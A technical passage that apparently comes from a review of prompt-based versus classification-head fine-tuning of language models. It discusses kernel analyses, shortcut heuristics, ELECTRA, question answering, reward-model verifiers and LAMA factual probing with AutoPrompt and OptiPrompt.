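**Linearization.** The score changes almost in proportion to the weights, so that f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

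**Fixed features.** The gradient ∇f(x; θ) stays close to ∇f(x; θ₀) throughout training.

Under these conditions, a training step on a text x′ changes the score of another text x by approximately

−η × (prediction error on x′) × K(x, x′), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

The prediction error is the same p − t as in the first training step above. K is the neural tangent kernel. It depends only on the pre-trained model, so a researcher can compute it once and predict the result of training as

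f(x; θ₀) + Σ_i α_i K(x, x_i)

with one coefficient α_i per training example for each class score. Fitting 32 coefficients replaces adjusting 125 million weights. If this kernel predictor does as well as fine-tuning, the pre-trained model's gradients already contained enough to learn the task from those examples.

The prediction error explains why a good prompt should help. Malladi and colleagues illustrate this with a linear network, f(x) = V · W U x, where training changes W and U. One step changes the score by

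V · ΔW U x + V · W ΔU x + V · ΔW ΔU x

The first two terms are the linear approximation, and the third is what that approximation leaves out. ΔW and ΔU are each proportional to the prediction error, so the first two terms grow with the error and the third grows with its square. Ignoring constants, the third term is about 12% of the size of the others when the error is 0.12, as in the cloze example, and about 50% when the error is 0.5, which is typical of an untrained head.

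"A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning" extends the idea of a natural task from frozen models to fine-tuning. A task is natural in this sense if the prompted model's error before training shrinks to zero as the network becomes infinitely wide. The paper proves that, under some technical assumptions, prompt-based fine-tuning on such a task shows kernel behaviour. A randomly initialised classification head can't meet the condition because its initial error doesn't shrink with width.

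It is less clear whether real tasks meet this assumption. Malladi and colleagues compared the average error of RoBERTa-base and the wider RoBERTa-large on nine tasks. The larger model's error was lower on four, the same on two and higher on three. RoBERTa-large is also deeper, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of width, but it gives the assumption little support.

### How often fine-tuning behaves this way

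The main experiments cover 14 tasks with 16 and 64 examples per class, using RoBERTa-base, five random training sets and the hand-written templates of Gao and colleagues. They also test the cloze classifier without any labelled examples. It correctly classifies 79.0% of SST-2's film reviews and 86.2% of CR's product reviews, but its accuracy on the sentence-pair tasks RTE and QNLI is 53.1% and 51.2%, barely better than guessing.

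Malladi and colleagues say the kernel solves a task if it reaches at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's score. They count 12 of the 14 tasks as consistently solved, and 8 of those show kernel behaviour in training. On SST-2 with 16 examples per class, the kernel scores 88.3 and fine-tuning scores 89.0. The count of 12 is a little generous, because with ordinary gradient descent the kernel's average scores on TREC, MNLI and SNLI fall below the 90% threshold at both training sizes.

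The criteria for kernel behaviour are also loose. The linearization criterion is met if the linear approximation recovers half of the improvement from fine-tuning. Features count as fixed if the kernel's entries change by less than 200% on average. On the sentiment tasks the actual changes are much smaller, such as 39% on SST-2 and 14% on MR with 16 examples per class.

The kernel falls furthest below fine-tuning on TREC, where it scores 56.0 and fine-tuning scores 80.3 with 16 examples per class. On MNLI, the scores are 53.0 and 59.2.

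Malladi and colleagues suggest that the templates fit these tasks badly. The TREC template adds only a colon. On MNLI and SNLI, putting "Maybe" between two sentences is often ungrammatical. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, but some evidence supports it. RTE uses the same template as MNLI without the "Maybe" class, and on RTE the kernel matches fine-tuning at 60.0. Removing "It was" from the SST-2 template lowers the kernel's score from 88.3 to 78.3.

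That last test shows that high accuracy doesn't require kernel behaviour. Fine-tuning scores 88.1 without "It was", only 0.9 points lower than with it. The natural wording means the model has to change less, but fine-tuning can evidently make the larger change from 32 examples. This may be why templates with no added words often worked nearly as well in the earlier comparisons.

Accuracy before fine-tuning does not by itself determine whether fine-tuning shows kernel behaviour. The kernel does well on RTE, where the model is close to chance before fine-tuning, and poorly on MNLI, where the model is already well above chance at 48.1%. Malladi and colleagues leave this as an open question about entailment tasks.

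### With a head that has already learned

To see how much the prompt matters, Malladi and colleagues repeated the experiment with a classification head on the start marker's vector. The table shows results for nine of the tasks with 64 examples per class, using F1 for QQP and accuracy for the others.

| Task | Head, fine-tuned | Head, kernel | Gap | Prompt, fine-tuned | Prompt, kernel | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
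| SST-2 | 85.6 | 77.7 | 7.9 | 89.7 | 89.2 | 0.5 |
| MR | 83.4 | 73.6 | 9.8 | 85.8 | 86.4 | −0.6 |
| CR | 92.7 | 82.6 | 10.1 | 94.3 | 93.7 | 0.6 |
| QQP | 64.8 | 48.4 | 16.4 | 69.2 | 66.4 | 2.8 |
| QNLI | 65.4 | 54.4 | 11.0 | 72.8 | 67.3 | 5.5 |
| RTE | 53.6 | 50.0 | 3.6 | 68.9 | 66.5 | 2.4 |
| SNLI | 61.9 | 50.1 | 11.8 | 77.3 | 65.5 | 11.8 |
| MNLI | 50.0 | 42.6 | 7.4 | 68.7 | 60.4 | 8.3 |
| TREC | 86.8 | 81.9 | 4.9 | 93.2 | 77.8 | 15.4 |

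The sentiment tasks are better evidence than QQP, with gaps of 8 to 10 points for the head and almost none for the prompt. The head's gap of about 16 points on QQP, compared with about 3 for the prompt, is the most quoted figure but one of the least reliable, because the unprompted kernel's score there has a standard deviation of 19.3. Across all 14 tasks, the prompt narrows the gap on ten, leaves it unchanged on two (SNLI and a news-topic task) and widens it on MNLI and TREC.

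In this comparison, Malladi and colleagues first trained the head on the labelled examples with the rest of the network frozen, then fine-tuned everything. They did this because kernel behaviour keeps a model close to its starting point, so starting with a random head would have made the comparison unfair. Kumar and colleagues recommend the same procedure, but even with it, the head still needed more than a small change in the weights.

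The head also remained much less accurate than the prompt. With 16 examples per class and ordinary gradient descent, the prompt scored higher on 13 of the 14 tasks, and its average lead across all 14 was 10.8 points. On SST-2 the prompt scored 89.0 and the head 79.7, and on SNLI they scored 65.7 and 41.3. With 64 examples per class, the average lead was 6.2 points. Random starting weights therefore can't be the whole reason heads do worse with few labels.

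One possible reason is that the start marker's vector contains less usable information about the task than the vector at the blank. Another is that a head trained on 32 examples may still point in a poor direction. RoBERTa-base's vectors have 768 entries, and 32 points in that many dimensions can nearly always be separated perfectly in countless ways, most of which would fail on new reviews. "Great" and "terrible" avoid this problem because their vectors were learned from a huge amount of text. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

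More recent studies examine whether larger models also stay close to their starting point. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that the kernel remains stable for sufficiently wide generative networks, as the paper defines them, that start from pre-trained weights. In practice, *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) found that the kernel of a large language model changes during fine-tuning, but mostly in size, since the cosine between the old and new kernels stayed above 0.99. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) includes a related check on LLaMA-3-8B.

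Kernel behaviour is not automatic, however. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, bring it about deliberately by adding a penalty to the loss for moving away from the pre-trained weights:

(λ/2) ‖θ − θ₀‖²

A larger λ keeps the weights closer to where they started, but if it is too large the model can't learn the task well.

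### Shortcuts that the untrained model resisted

Starting from meaningful class vectors doesn't protect everything the model learned in pre-training. *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning* (Utama, Moosavi and colleagues, 2021) examines the well-known shortcut of assuming that one sentence implies another because they share most of their words. For example, "The managers near the scientist resigned" contains every word of "The scientist resigned" but doesn't imply it.

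They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with cloze prompts on MNLI, SNLI and QQP, using 16 to 512 examples per class and five random training sets for each size. They then tested each model on ordinary examples and on a challenge set in which word overlap is misleading: HANS for MNLI, Scramble for SNLI and PAWS for QQP. The table shows median scores, with F1 for QQP and PAWS and accuracy for the rest.

| Model | MNLI | HANS | SNLI | Scramble | QQP | PAWS |
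|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloze, no training | 51.1 | 62.6 | 49.7 | 64.7 | 35.4 | 51.8 |
| Cloze, 512 examples per class | 84.3 | 54.8 | 88.1 | 50.1 | 82.1 | 29.6 |
| Head, 512 examples per class | 81.4 | 52.6 | 86.5 | 49.8 | 80.9 | 26.8 |
| Cloze with a penalty, 512 per class | 82.7 | 60.2 | 87.6 | 55.4 | 81.5 | 37.1 |

Training raised the ordinary scores by 33 to 47 points and lowered all three challenge scores, which fell gradually as the training sets grew. The trained models had learned to answer "Yes" when the words in the two sentences matched. In the part of HANS where the second sentence uses only words from the first, they therefore classified every entailment correctly but fewer than 10% of the non-entailments.

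The untrained model resisted the shortcut only modestly. It scored 62.6% on HANS, where a model that never answered "Yes" would score 50% because half of the examples are true entailments. Still, it was distinguishing some true cases from false ones, and training removed most of that ability. Utama and colleagues attribute the loss to training sets that contain few or no counterexamples to the shortcut. Changing the number of passes through the data made little difference, which also suggests that the examples caused the loss.

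Fine-tuning with a head scored 0.3 to 2.8 points lower than fine-tuning with a prompt on all three challenge sets. The prompt's advantage on ordinary examples therefore gave the model little extra protection against the shortcut.

A penalty for moving away from the pre-trained weights, of the same form as the one above, helped more. It recovered 5.4 of the 7.8 points lost on HANS, 5.3 of 14.6 on Scramble and 7.5 of 22.2 on PAWS, and lowered accuracy on ordinary examples by at most 1.6 points. Freezing the lower layers gave mixed results. With 18 layers frozen, accuracy rose to 61.6 on HANS but fell to 76.5 on MNLI and 45.3 on Scramble. The penalty adds no counterexamples to the training data, so the accuracy it recovers most likely comes from what the model learned in pre-training.

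## Other training objectives and current generative models

If the cloze format helps because it matches masked-word pre-training, a model pre-trained with a different objective should do best with a different format. Researchers have tested this both by adapting the format to an existing model and by changing the pre-training to suit the task.

### A model that detects replaced words

ELECTRA, introduced in 2020, is pre-trained with a different objective. A small masked language model replaces some words of a text with plausible guesses, and the main network predicts for every token whether it is original. The main network's output layer gives a single probability that a token is original. It has no vectors for words such as "great" and "terrible", so ELECTRA can't fill a blank.

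Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Prompting ELECTRA*, wrote the label words into the template instead. The network reads a film review followed by "It was great.", then the same review followed by "It was terrible.", and the word with the higher H gives the class. Fine-tuning minimizes

loss = −log H(right word) − Σ log(1 − H(wrong word))

where the sum runs over the other label words. This adds no new parameters, but it needs one pass through the network per class.

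The table shows average accuracy over nine tasks with the smaller version of each model. The trained classifiers had 16 examples per class.

| Model | Pre-training text | Prompt, no training | Head, trained | Prompt, trained | Gain over head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 16 GB | 48.0 | 59.0 | 61.7 | 2.7 |
| RoBERTa | 160 GB | 57.3 | 60.9 | 68.7 | 7.9 |
| ELECTRA | 16 GB | 60.8 | 62.1 | 71.9 | 9.8 |

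BERT and ELECTRA are the most closely matched pair, because they were pre-trained on the same text for the same number of steps. Prompting improves ELECTRA's scores far more than BERT's. Part of the difference comes from QNLI, where prompting lowers BERT's score by 12.4 points, but without that task the gains are still 4.6 points for BERT and 10.9 for ELECTRA. So the benefit of prompting doesn't depend on filling in blanks, as long as the format suits the model.

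It is less clear that ELECTRA benefits more than RoBERTa. On the four tasks where Xia and colleagues also tested the large versions, both models gain about 13 points on average.

"Prompting ELECTRA" (Xia et al., 2022) suggests that ELECTRA's training objective helps it tell opposites apart. A masked language model often gives "great" a high probability where the original word was "terrible", since both fit the sentence. RoBERTa did this even on sentences from its own pre-training text. The small masked language model that generates ELECTRA's replacement words probably makes the same mistake, which would train the main network to reject "great" in such places. This explanation is plausible, but the paper does not test it by retraining ELECTRA.

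A second experiment is harder to explain by matching. On four multiple-choice tasks with 32 examples, Xia and colleagues applied ELECTRA's pre-trained output layer either to the words of each answer option or to the start marker. The layer was pre-trained mainly to judge words, so the words should be the better match. With the large model, however, the start marker did better on three of the four tasks, for example by 96.0 to 89.0 on COPA. RoBERTa-large with a new head on the start marker scored 76.0 on COPA. The start marker can evidently work well with few examples, although ELECTRA may just be a better model than RoBERTa for these tasks.

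### Question answering

In extractive question answering, the answer is a phrase in a given passage. The usual head has two new vectors, one to score each token as the start of the answer and one to score it as the end.

*FewshotQA* (Chada and Natarajan, 2021) compared this head with a cloze-like format on BART, which was pre-trained to restore text with missing phrases. The input is the question, then "Answer:" with a mask symbol, then the passage. The model has to repeat the question and fill in the answer. Scores are F1, which here measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

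With 16 training examples, the head averaged 6.5 over eight datasets and the cloze-like format 40.7. On SQuAD, a standard set of questions about Wikipedia articles, the scores were 10.4 and 55.5. With 128 examples the average gap was still about 31 points. (The paper gives two different scores for the cloze-like format on one dataset, NewsQA, and these averages use the lower one.)

This gap is much larger than any in the RoBERTa comparisons, yet the head has only 1,536 new parameters, fewer than the 2,048 in the film-review example. So the number of untrained weights can't be the main problem. Pointing to a position in a passage is a new kind of task for the whole network.

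Chada and Natarajan also had BART generate the answer without a mask symbol in the input. On the two datasets they tested, this beat the head but did worse than the formats with the mask symbol, so some of the gain comes from generating text and some from making the input look like pre-training. Generation may also help because the model can produce an answer it learned in pre-training without finding it in the passage. The score on TriviaQA was about 50 with both 16 and 128 examples, which would fit this explanation, but the experiment doesn't test it.

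Ram, Kirstain and colleagues (2021), in *Few-Shot Question Answering by Pretraining Span Selection*, kept the pointing task and changed the pre-training. Their model, Splinter, learned from phrases that occur more than once in a passage. If "Roosevelt" appears three times, the procedure replaces two of them with a question symbol, and the model has to point to the remaining one. For fine-tuning, they put the same symbol after a real question. *Aligning the Pretraining and Finetuning Objectives of Language Models* (2020) had already proposed adding task-like objectives to pre-training so that a few hundred examples would be enough.

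The table compares Splinter on SQuAD with a masked language model that Ram and colleagues trained with the same code, text and settings.

| Training examples | Masked language model | Splinter |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18.2 | 54.6 |
| 128 | 55.8 | 72.7 |
| 1,024 | 77.8 | 82.8 |
| Full dataset | 92.0 | 92.2 |

Splinter's advantage is large with few examples and almost vanishes with the full dataset, much like the advantage of prompts. But Ram and colleagues replaced its pre-trained output layer with a randomly initialized one before fine-tuning, because real answers might differ from repeated phrases. Keeping the pre-trained layer helped mainly with very few examples, simple questions and text similar to Wikipedia. Most of Splinter's gain must therefore come from what the rest of the network learned.

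Splinter also changed less during fine-tuning than the masked language model did. With 128 SQuAD training examples, the average cosine between a token's vectors before and after fine-tuning was 0.89 for Splinter and 0.19 for the masked language model. This fits the earlier finding that a well-matched task often needs only a small change to the network. Reusing the output layer is one way to get a good match, but pre-training can also prepare the network for a new layer.

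### ModernBERT with full training sets

ModernBERT-Large is a masked language model with 395 million parameters. It has a newer design than RoBERTa and was trained on more varied text. In *It's All in The [MASK]*, Clavié, Cooper and Warner (2025) trained it further on 20 million examples from FLAN, a collection of tasks written as instructions. They kept only examples with a one-token answer and had the model predict that token at a mask symbol.

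Clavié and colleagues meant to use ordinary word masking for a fifth of the examples, to keep the model from forgetting its earlier training. A labelling bug made the mask symbol the correct answer in all of these. The model trained with the bug scored 43.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 41.8% with the bug fixed and 37.1% with no masking examples of this kind. The researchers kept the bug and suggest that the dummy examples act as regularization, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely.

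They then used the resulting model's word-prediction layer to fine-tune it on seven full datasets, and compared it with an ordinary ModernBERT that used a classification head.

| Task | Head | Word-prediction layer |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 90.8 | 91.03 |
| Yahoo! (topics of questions) | 77.75 | 77.88 |
| 20 Newsgroups (topics of posts) | 73.96 | 73.96 |
| AG News | 95.34 | 95.24 |
| SST-2 | 97.1 | 96.22 |
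| IMDB (long film reviews) | 96.52 | 97.2 |
| SST-5 | 59.28 | 61.13 |
| Average | 84.39 | 84.67 |

The averages differ by 0.28 points, entirely because of SST-5. Without that task, they are 88.58 and 88.59. The comparison also favours the word-prediction layer, because only that model was trained on the 20 million instruction examples. A fair test would put a classification head on the instruction-trained model too. The head's scores on MNLI and SST-2 also come from the original ModernBERT paper instead of new runs. The table does show that using the word-prediction layer need not reduce accuracy when labels are plentiful.

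The choice of pre-trained model made a bigger difference. Clavié and colleagues gave ModernBERT and two other masked language models the same instruction training, then tested all three on MMLU without task-specific training. ModernBERT scored 43.1%, GTE-en-MLM-Large 36.7% and RoBERTa-large 33.1%, compared with 25% for guessing. GTE has a modern design but was trained on less varied text than ModernBERT, so Clavié and colleagues conclude that varied text matters most and design somewhat less.

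The three models differ in other ways, and training on more varied text should improve MMLU scores in any format because MMLU tests knowledge. Still, Clavié and colleagues note that RoBERTa is almost competitive with ModernBERT when both use a head. In the earlier comparison of BERT and RoBERTa, better pre-training also mostly helped the cloze format more than it helped the head.

### Reward models and verifiers

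Developers of generative models face the same choice of format when they build a reward model, which scores another model's answers. The usual kind, called scalar or discriminative, outputs a number directly, as a classification head does, while a generative reward model writes its verdict in words. A reward model that judges whether a solution is correct is called a verifier.

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained Google's Gemma models in both formats on mathematics problems and word puzzles. In the simple generative version, the model reads a problem and a proposed solution, followed by "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and the score is the probability of "Yes". This is almost exactly a cloze classifier. In the longer version, the model first writes out a check of the solution. It does this K times, usually 32, and the score is an average:

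score = (1/K) Σ_k p("Yes" | problem, solution, k-th written check)

Each verifier picked the best of several solutions. When the generative verifiers did not write out a check, they performed only about as well as the discriminative ones or slightly better. That small advantage may not come from the format, because the generative verifiers were also trained to write correct solutions, which improved their judgement. The training data included up to 32 solutions for each of about 7,200 school mathematics problems, and with that much data, any advantage the generative format has with few examples could have faded.

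The written check made a larger difference. In one problem, someone spends 4 hours writing a song, 2 hours recording it and 90 minutes editing it, and the question is what percentage of the time went on editing. The proposed solution divides 90 minutes by 7.5 hours and gets 12%. The discriminative verifier gave this solution a score of 0.84. The generative verifier wrote that the editing time should be in hours, which gives 20%, and gave the solution a score of 0.25.

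On a set of competition problems harder than any in training, the verifier with written checks matched the discriminative verifier's best result while choosing from 6.4 times fewer solutions. It also led by 0.5 to 3.5 points on four mathematics subjects from MMLU. These gains combine the effects of reasoning, averaging 32 attempts and training on writing solutions, so they are not evidence that a word is a better output than a number.

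The generative format is not the only one that can benefit from reasoning, since a model can also reason in words and then give its score through a head. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes reward models that write a critique and then output a number. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) trains the written reasoning and the scalar model together.

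Scalar models remain competitive. *Think Twice* (2025) reports that one with 70 billion parameters scored 95.1, the highest result, on RewardBench, a common test of reward models. Models that wrote a critique first did not consistently beat scalar ones. Models trained to reason at greater length beat both kinds, but only above about 14 billion parameters. The paper's own reasoning model, with 14 billion, scored 92.1 on RewardBench and 85.9 on RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to subtle errors. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) lists a newer scalar model with 8 billion parameters at 93.7 and 82.6 on the same two tests. These models differ in size and training data, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the format.

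A classification head needs less computation than generated checks. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) points out that checking N solutions M times each takes N(1 + M) long pieces of generated text, including the solutions, so 32 solutions with 32 checks of each take 1,056 pieces. A discriminative verifier needs only the 32 solutions and one quick pass over each, and the saved computation can be used to generate more solutions. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* combines quick scoring with slower reasoning to reduce the computation needed.

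### Text classification with generative models

Three studies of ordinary text classification fine-tuned generative models in two ways, with a new classification head and to produce the label as text. They used LoRA for nearly all of the models. *Label Supervised LLaMA Finetuning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) used full training sets of 8,540 to 120,000 examples. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (Yousefiramandi and Cooney, 2025) sorted patents into five classes. *Speech-Based Cognitive Screening* (Taherinezhad, Momeni Nezhad and colleagues, 2025) used 116 examples to train models to recognize cognitive impairment from transcripts of people describing a picture. The table gives accuracy for the first study and F1 scores, multiplied by 100, for the other two.

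| Study | Task | Model | Head | Label as text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | SST-2 | LLaMA-2-7B | 96.7 | 92.0 |
| | AG News | LLaMA-2-7B | 95.4 | 52.4 |
| | Financial tweets | LLaMA-2-7B | 91.9 | 68.7 |
| | SST-5 | LLaMA-2-7B | 62.3 | 43.4 |
| Yousefiramandi and Cooney | Patents | Gemma-2-2B | 82.8 | 82.3 |
| | | Llama-3.2-1B | 84.7 | 77.0 |
| | | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 60.4 | 80.0 |
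| | | Llama-3.2-3B | 84.9 | 82.8 |
| | | Mistral-7B | 82.6 | 85.3 |
| Taherinezhad and colleagues | Speech | LLaMA 3B | 75 | 83 |
| | | LLaMA 8B | 80 | 81 |
| | | LLaMA 70B | 73 | 83 |
| | | Ministral 8B | 66 | 79 |
| | | MedAlpaca 7B | 82 | 6 |

The head scores higher in every comparison in the first study, but the text baseline there looks badly trained. It got only 52.4% on AG News, where the small BERT gets 94.5% and GPT-3 gets 84.3% from a few examples in its prompt. A model that writes out a label can also lose points by wording it wrongly, as Lim and Lim found with multiple-choice questions. The study shows that a head on a generative model works very well with thousands of labeled examples, but it is poor evidence that generating the label can't work well too.

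Yousefiramandi and Cooney compared a strong model with a head against a strong model producing text on two patent tasks, and the results were close. The difference was not significant on the first task (p = 0.24) or on the second, where a text can have several labels (p = 0.51). These tests compared different models, and the text format had many more trainable weights. The averages across runs also leave out four runs with a head on Llama-3.2-3B that failed to train properly, which makes the head look more reliable than it was.

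The speech study has the fewest labels, and the text format beats the head with four of its five models. Both formats used the same prompts, and the study reports reasoning prompts separately, so neither prompt differences nor reasoning can explain the result. But the head has three new layers instead of the usual one, and 116 examples are few for training them. The test set has only 71 people, so a few different answers could change the ranking. The text format can also fail outright, as it did with MedAlpaca, which scored 6. Taherinezhad and colleagues attribute this to the model's trouble producing the right label token, and with a head the same model did about as well as the best of the others.

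These comparisons roughly agree with the RoBERTa results. With thousands of labels, a classification head is at least as accurate as predicting a word and takes less compute to run. With around a hundred, predicting a word may still have an advantage, but the evidence is one small study. Results from late 2025 and 2026 don't favor either output format in general, and they suggest that reasoning before the answer matters more than format on hard problems. A large model may be unnecessary for routine classification. The smaller ModernBERT with a head scored 85.2 on the patent task and ran about 20 times as fast as Llama-3.2-1B with a head.

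### What instruction tuning changes

Instruction tuning trains a model on many tasks written as requests with answers, so a prompt can then resemble the model's training data without resembling ordinary prose. "It was ____." suits a model without instruction tuning, because people write such sentences after describing a film. A list of options marked A to D, followed by "Answer:" and a blank, is rare in most prose but common in instruction data. Label words can change in the same way. "A" doesn't describe a film, but an instruction-tuned model has been trained to use it for whatever option the prompt assigns to it.

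This might explain why Clavié and colleagues could use plain prompts with little adjustment for each task. Their three-model comparison also shows the limits of such training, since RoBERTa scored 10 points lower than ModernBERT on MMLU after training on the same instruction examples. For models trained to reason before they answer, writing out a check also resembles their training. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* builds on Qwen3 models partly because they can already reason before answering.

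If instruction tuning makes text answers more natural, it should favour them over a new head. The patent study allows one check of this, because it includes Llama-3.2-1B before and after instruction tuning. The head's score fell from 84.7 to 60.4, while the text format's rose from 77.0 to 80.0. On the patents with several labels, the head fell from 78.7 to 60.2, and the text format also fell, from 78.4 to 76.2. Yousefiramandi and Cooney report that the head on the instruction-tuned model failed to converge on either task, so its low scores may reflect a training problem specific to that model. The text format improved on one task and got worse on the other, so these results don't clearly show that instruction tuning helped it.

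## Cloze prompts as tests of stored facts

When a classifier improves after training on a few labelled examples, the examples may have taught the model something new or helped it use what it had already learned. Factual cloze prompts test stored knowledge more directly because they require no fine-tuning. If a model completes "Dante was born in ____" with "Florence", it either stored the fact during pre-training or guessed correctly.

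### The LAMA benchmark

In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into a benchmark called LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis). Its largest part, T-REx, has 34,039 facts from the public database Wikidata and covers 41 relations, such as place of birth, employer and official language. The smaller parts are 5,527 facts about people's births and deaths (Google-RE), 11,458 common-sense facts (ConceptNet), and 305 SQuAD questions rewritten as sentences with a gap.

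Each fact in T-REx has a subject, a relation and an object, such as Dante, place of birth and Florence. Petroni and colleagues wrote one template per relation, with a blank for the object. They inserted the subject and had the model rank about 21,000 words for the blank. The score is the percentage of facts for which the model ranks the correct object first, averaged over the relations. They used only single-token objects because multi-token answers would have required extra settings that affect the score.

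| Part of LAMA | Always the commonest answer | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx | 22.0 | 31.1 | 32.3 |
| Google-RE | 4.4 | 9.8 | 10.5 |
| ConceptNet | 4.8 | 15.6 | 19.2 |
| SQuAD | – | 14.1 | 17.4 |

On T-REx, BERT-large nearly matched the 33.8 scored by a system that extracted the facts from sentences stating them and had help matching names. BERT-large did far better on capitals (74.5) than on relations where a subject can have several correct objects, such as shared borders (24.3).

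These scores are less impressive next to the baseline in the first column of results, which always gives the most common object for each relation, regardless of the subject, and still scores 22.0 on T-REx. Petroni and colleagues also warn that BERT may answer correctly only because it has learned that certain names tend to occur together.

### Why a wrong answer shows less than a right one

Petroni and colleagues found that some relations had better templates than the ones they used, and argued that LAMA therefore gives a lower bound on what a model knows. Correct answers show that the model can retrieve those facts, but it may miss others only because the prompts were bad. *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which BERT wrongly completes "DirectX is developed by ____" with "Intel", but correctly completes "____ released the DirectX"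 with "Microsoft".

LAMA's template for citizenship is a more extreme case. BERT-base scores zero with "[X] is ____ citizen", where [X] stands for the subject, because the wording leads it to predict an adjective, while the benchmark accepts only names of countries. For example, it calls the Norwegian Jens Evensen "Danish". The same model scores 41.5 with "[X] is a citizen of ____".

The argument also assumes that correct answers come from stored facts. A model can guess correctly, so the score may not be a lower bound on the facts it has stored.

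### Searching for better prompts

If bad prompts keep a model from producing facts it has stored, better prompts should elicit more of them. Researchers searched for better prompts using up to about 1,000 additional Wikidata facts per relation, none of which were in the test set, and kept the model's weights fixed.

Jiang and colleagues collected candidate prompts in two ways. They searched Wikipedia for sentences containing both the subject and the object of a known fact and kept the words connecting them. They also paraphrased prompts by machine-translating them into German and back. The training facts then determined which prompt to use for each relation, or how to weight several prompts in a combined score:

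score(object) = Σ_i weight_i × log p(object | subject, prompt i)

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, let a program write the prompt. It puts five or seven mask symbols between the subject and the blank and replaces them with words, one position at a time. To find good replacements without trying the whole vocabulary, it scores each word w by

e_w · ∇ log p(correct object)

Here e_w is the word's input vector, and the gradient measures how changing the vector at that position would affect the probability of the correct object. The program runs the model with each of the highest-scoring words and keeps the best one. For citizenship, it produced the prompt "[X] m³ badminton pieces internationally representing ____".

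Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, used prompts that need not consist of words. Their method, OptiPrompt, places a few adjustable vectors around the blank and trains them by gradient descent to minimize −log p(correct object). The best version initializes them with the word vectors from the hand-written template.

| Prompt | What the training facts determine | BERT-base on T-REx |
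|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | nothing | 31.1 |
| Best single prompt (Jiang and colleagues) | which prompt to use | 34.1 |
| Weighted combination (Jiang and colleagues) | the weight of each prompt | 39.6 |
| AutoPrompt, five or seven words | every word | 42.9 or 43.3 |
| OptiPrompt | every number in the vectors | 48.6 |

If these scores are lower bounds, BERT-base stores nearly half of the facts in T-REx, and the hand-written templates missed more than a third of those. Shin and colleagues concluded that BERT contains more factual knowledge than earlier estimates suggested. But the score also rises when a prompt can encode more information from the training facts.

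### What a prompt can learn from other facts

Learning that Dante was born in Florence gives no information about where John Donne was born, but learning a thousand people's birthplaces shows which cities are common answers.

Suppose a test of the native-language relation has 100 facts, one per person. French is the answer for 60 people, and eight other languages are the answer for five people each. With a hand-written prompt, the model gets 30 of the French speakers and 15 of the others right, so it scores 45%. The prompt is then optimized on a thousand other people with a similar mix of languages, and the new prompt makes the model answer "French" for everyone, which scores 60%. By the lower-bound argument, the model knows 15 more facts than the first prompt showed, even though its answer no longer depends on the person.

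The example is invented, but AutoPrompt did the same thing on LAMA's question about which position an athlete plays. The hand-written prompt got 0.5% of the athletes right, and AutoPrompt's got 41.7%. The correct answer is "midfielder" for 397 of the 952 athletes, and AutoPrompt's prompt got all of those right and none of the others. Shin and colleagues had tried to prevent this by banning from their prompts proper nouns and any word that was an answer in the training facts, but they acknowledge that the prompts often just make the most common answer more likely.

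One remedy is to compute accuracy separately for each possible answer and then average. In the invented case, the prompt that always produces "French" gets 100% on one language and 0% on eight, an average of 11%, while the hand-written prompt averages 39%. Jiang and colleagues report this stricter score alongside the usual one. On T-REx, it lowers the score for constant guessing from 22.0 to 2.2. It also removes the advantage of their best single prompt, which scores 22.8, the same as the hand-written templates. The weighted combination still scores higher, at 26.6.

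### Controls for trained prompts

Zhong and colleagues tested how much a prompt could learn from the training facts alone. They began with simple classifiers with no language model. One that always gave the most common object in the training facts scored 17.3 on the test facts. A naive Bayes classifier, which also counts how often each word in a subject's name occurs with each object, scored 24.6. It learned, for example, that an organization with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA and that BMW makes the BMW M Coupe.

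They then trained OptiPrompt's vectors on a network with BERT's architecture but random weights. This network stores no facts, so any correct answers must come from what the prompt learned. It scored 19.9, mostly by giving the most common object, while the real BERT scored 50.8 on the same slightly reduced test set. AutoPrompt scored zero on the random network, probably because such a network is harder to steer with words than with vectors. Its prompts may still have learned which answers are common, since on the real BERT they produced the most common answer more than 95% of the time for six relations.

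Subtracting 19.9 from 50.8 leaves 30.9, almost exactly the hand-written templates' score on this test set (30.6). This does not show that OptiPrompt brought out nothing new, because many of the facts that a random network can predict are also ones BERT predicts correctly with a hand-written template.

To deal with this overlap, Zhong and colleagues divided the test facts into easy and hard ones. A fact counts as easy if naive Bayes predicted it, or if BERT predicted it after being fine-tuned on the training facts with either its weights or its word vectors initialized at random. The rest are hard.

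| Prompt | 10,546 easy facts | 23,493 hard facts |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| Best single prompt (Jiang and colleagues) | 47.0 | 25.6 |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6 | 33.0 |

AutoPrompt beats the hand-written templates by 26.7 points on easy facts but only 2.4 on hard ones, so most of its improvement could have come from the training facts. OptiPrompt gains 34.1 points on easy facts and 8.7 on hard ones.

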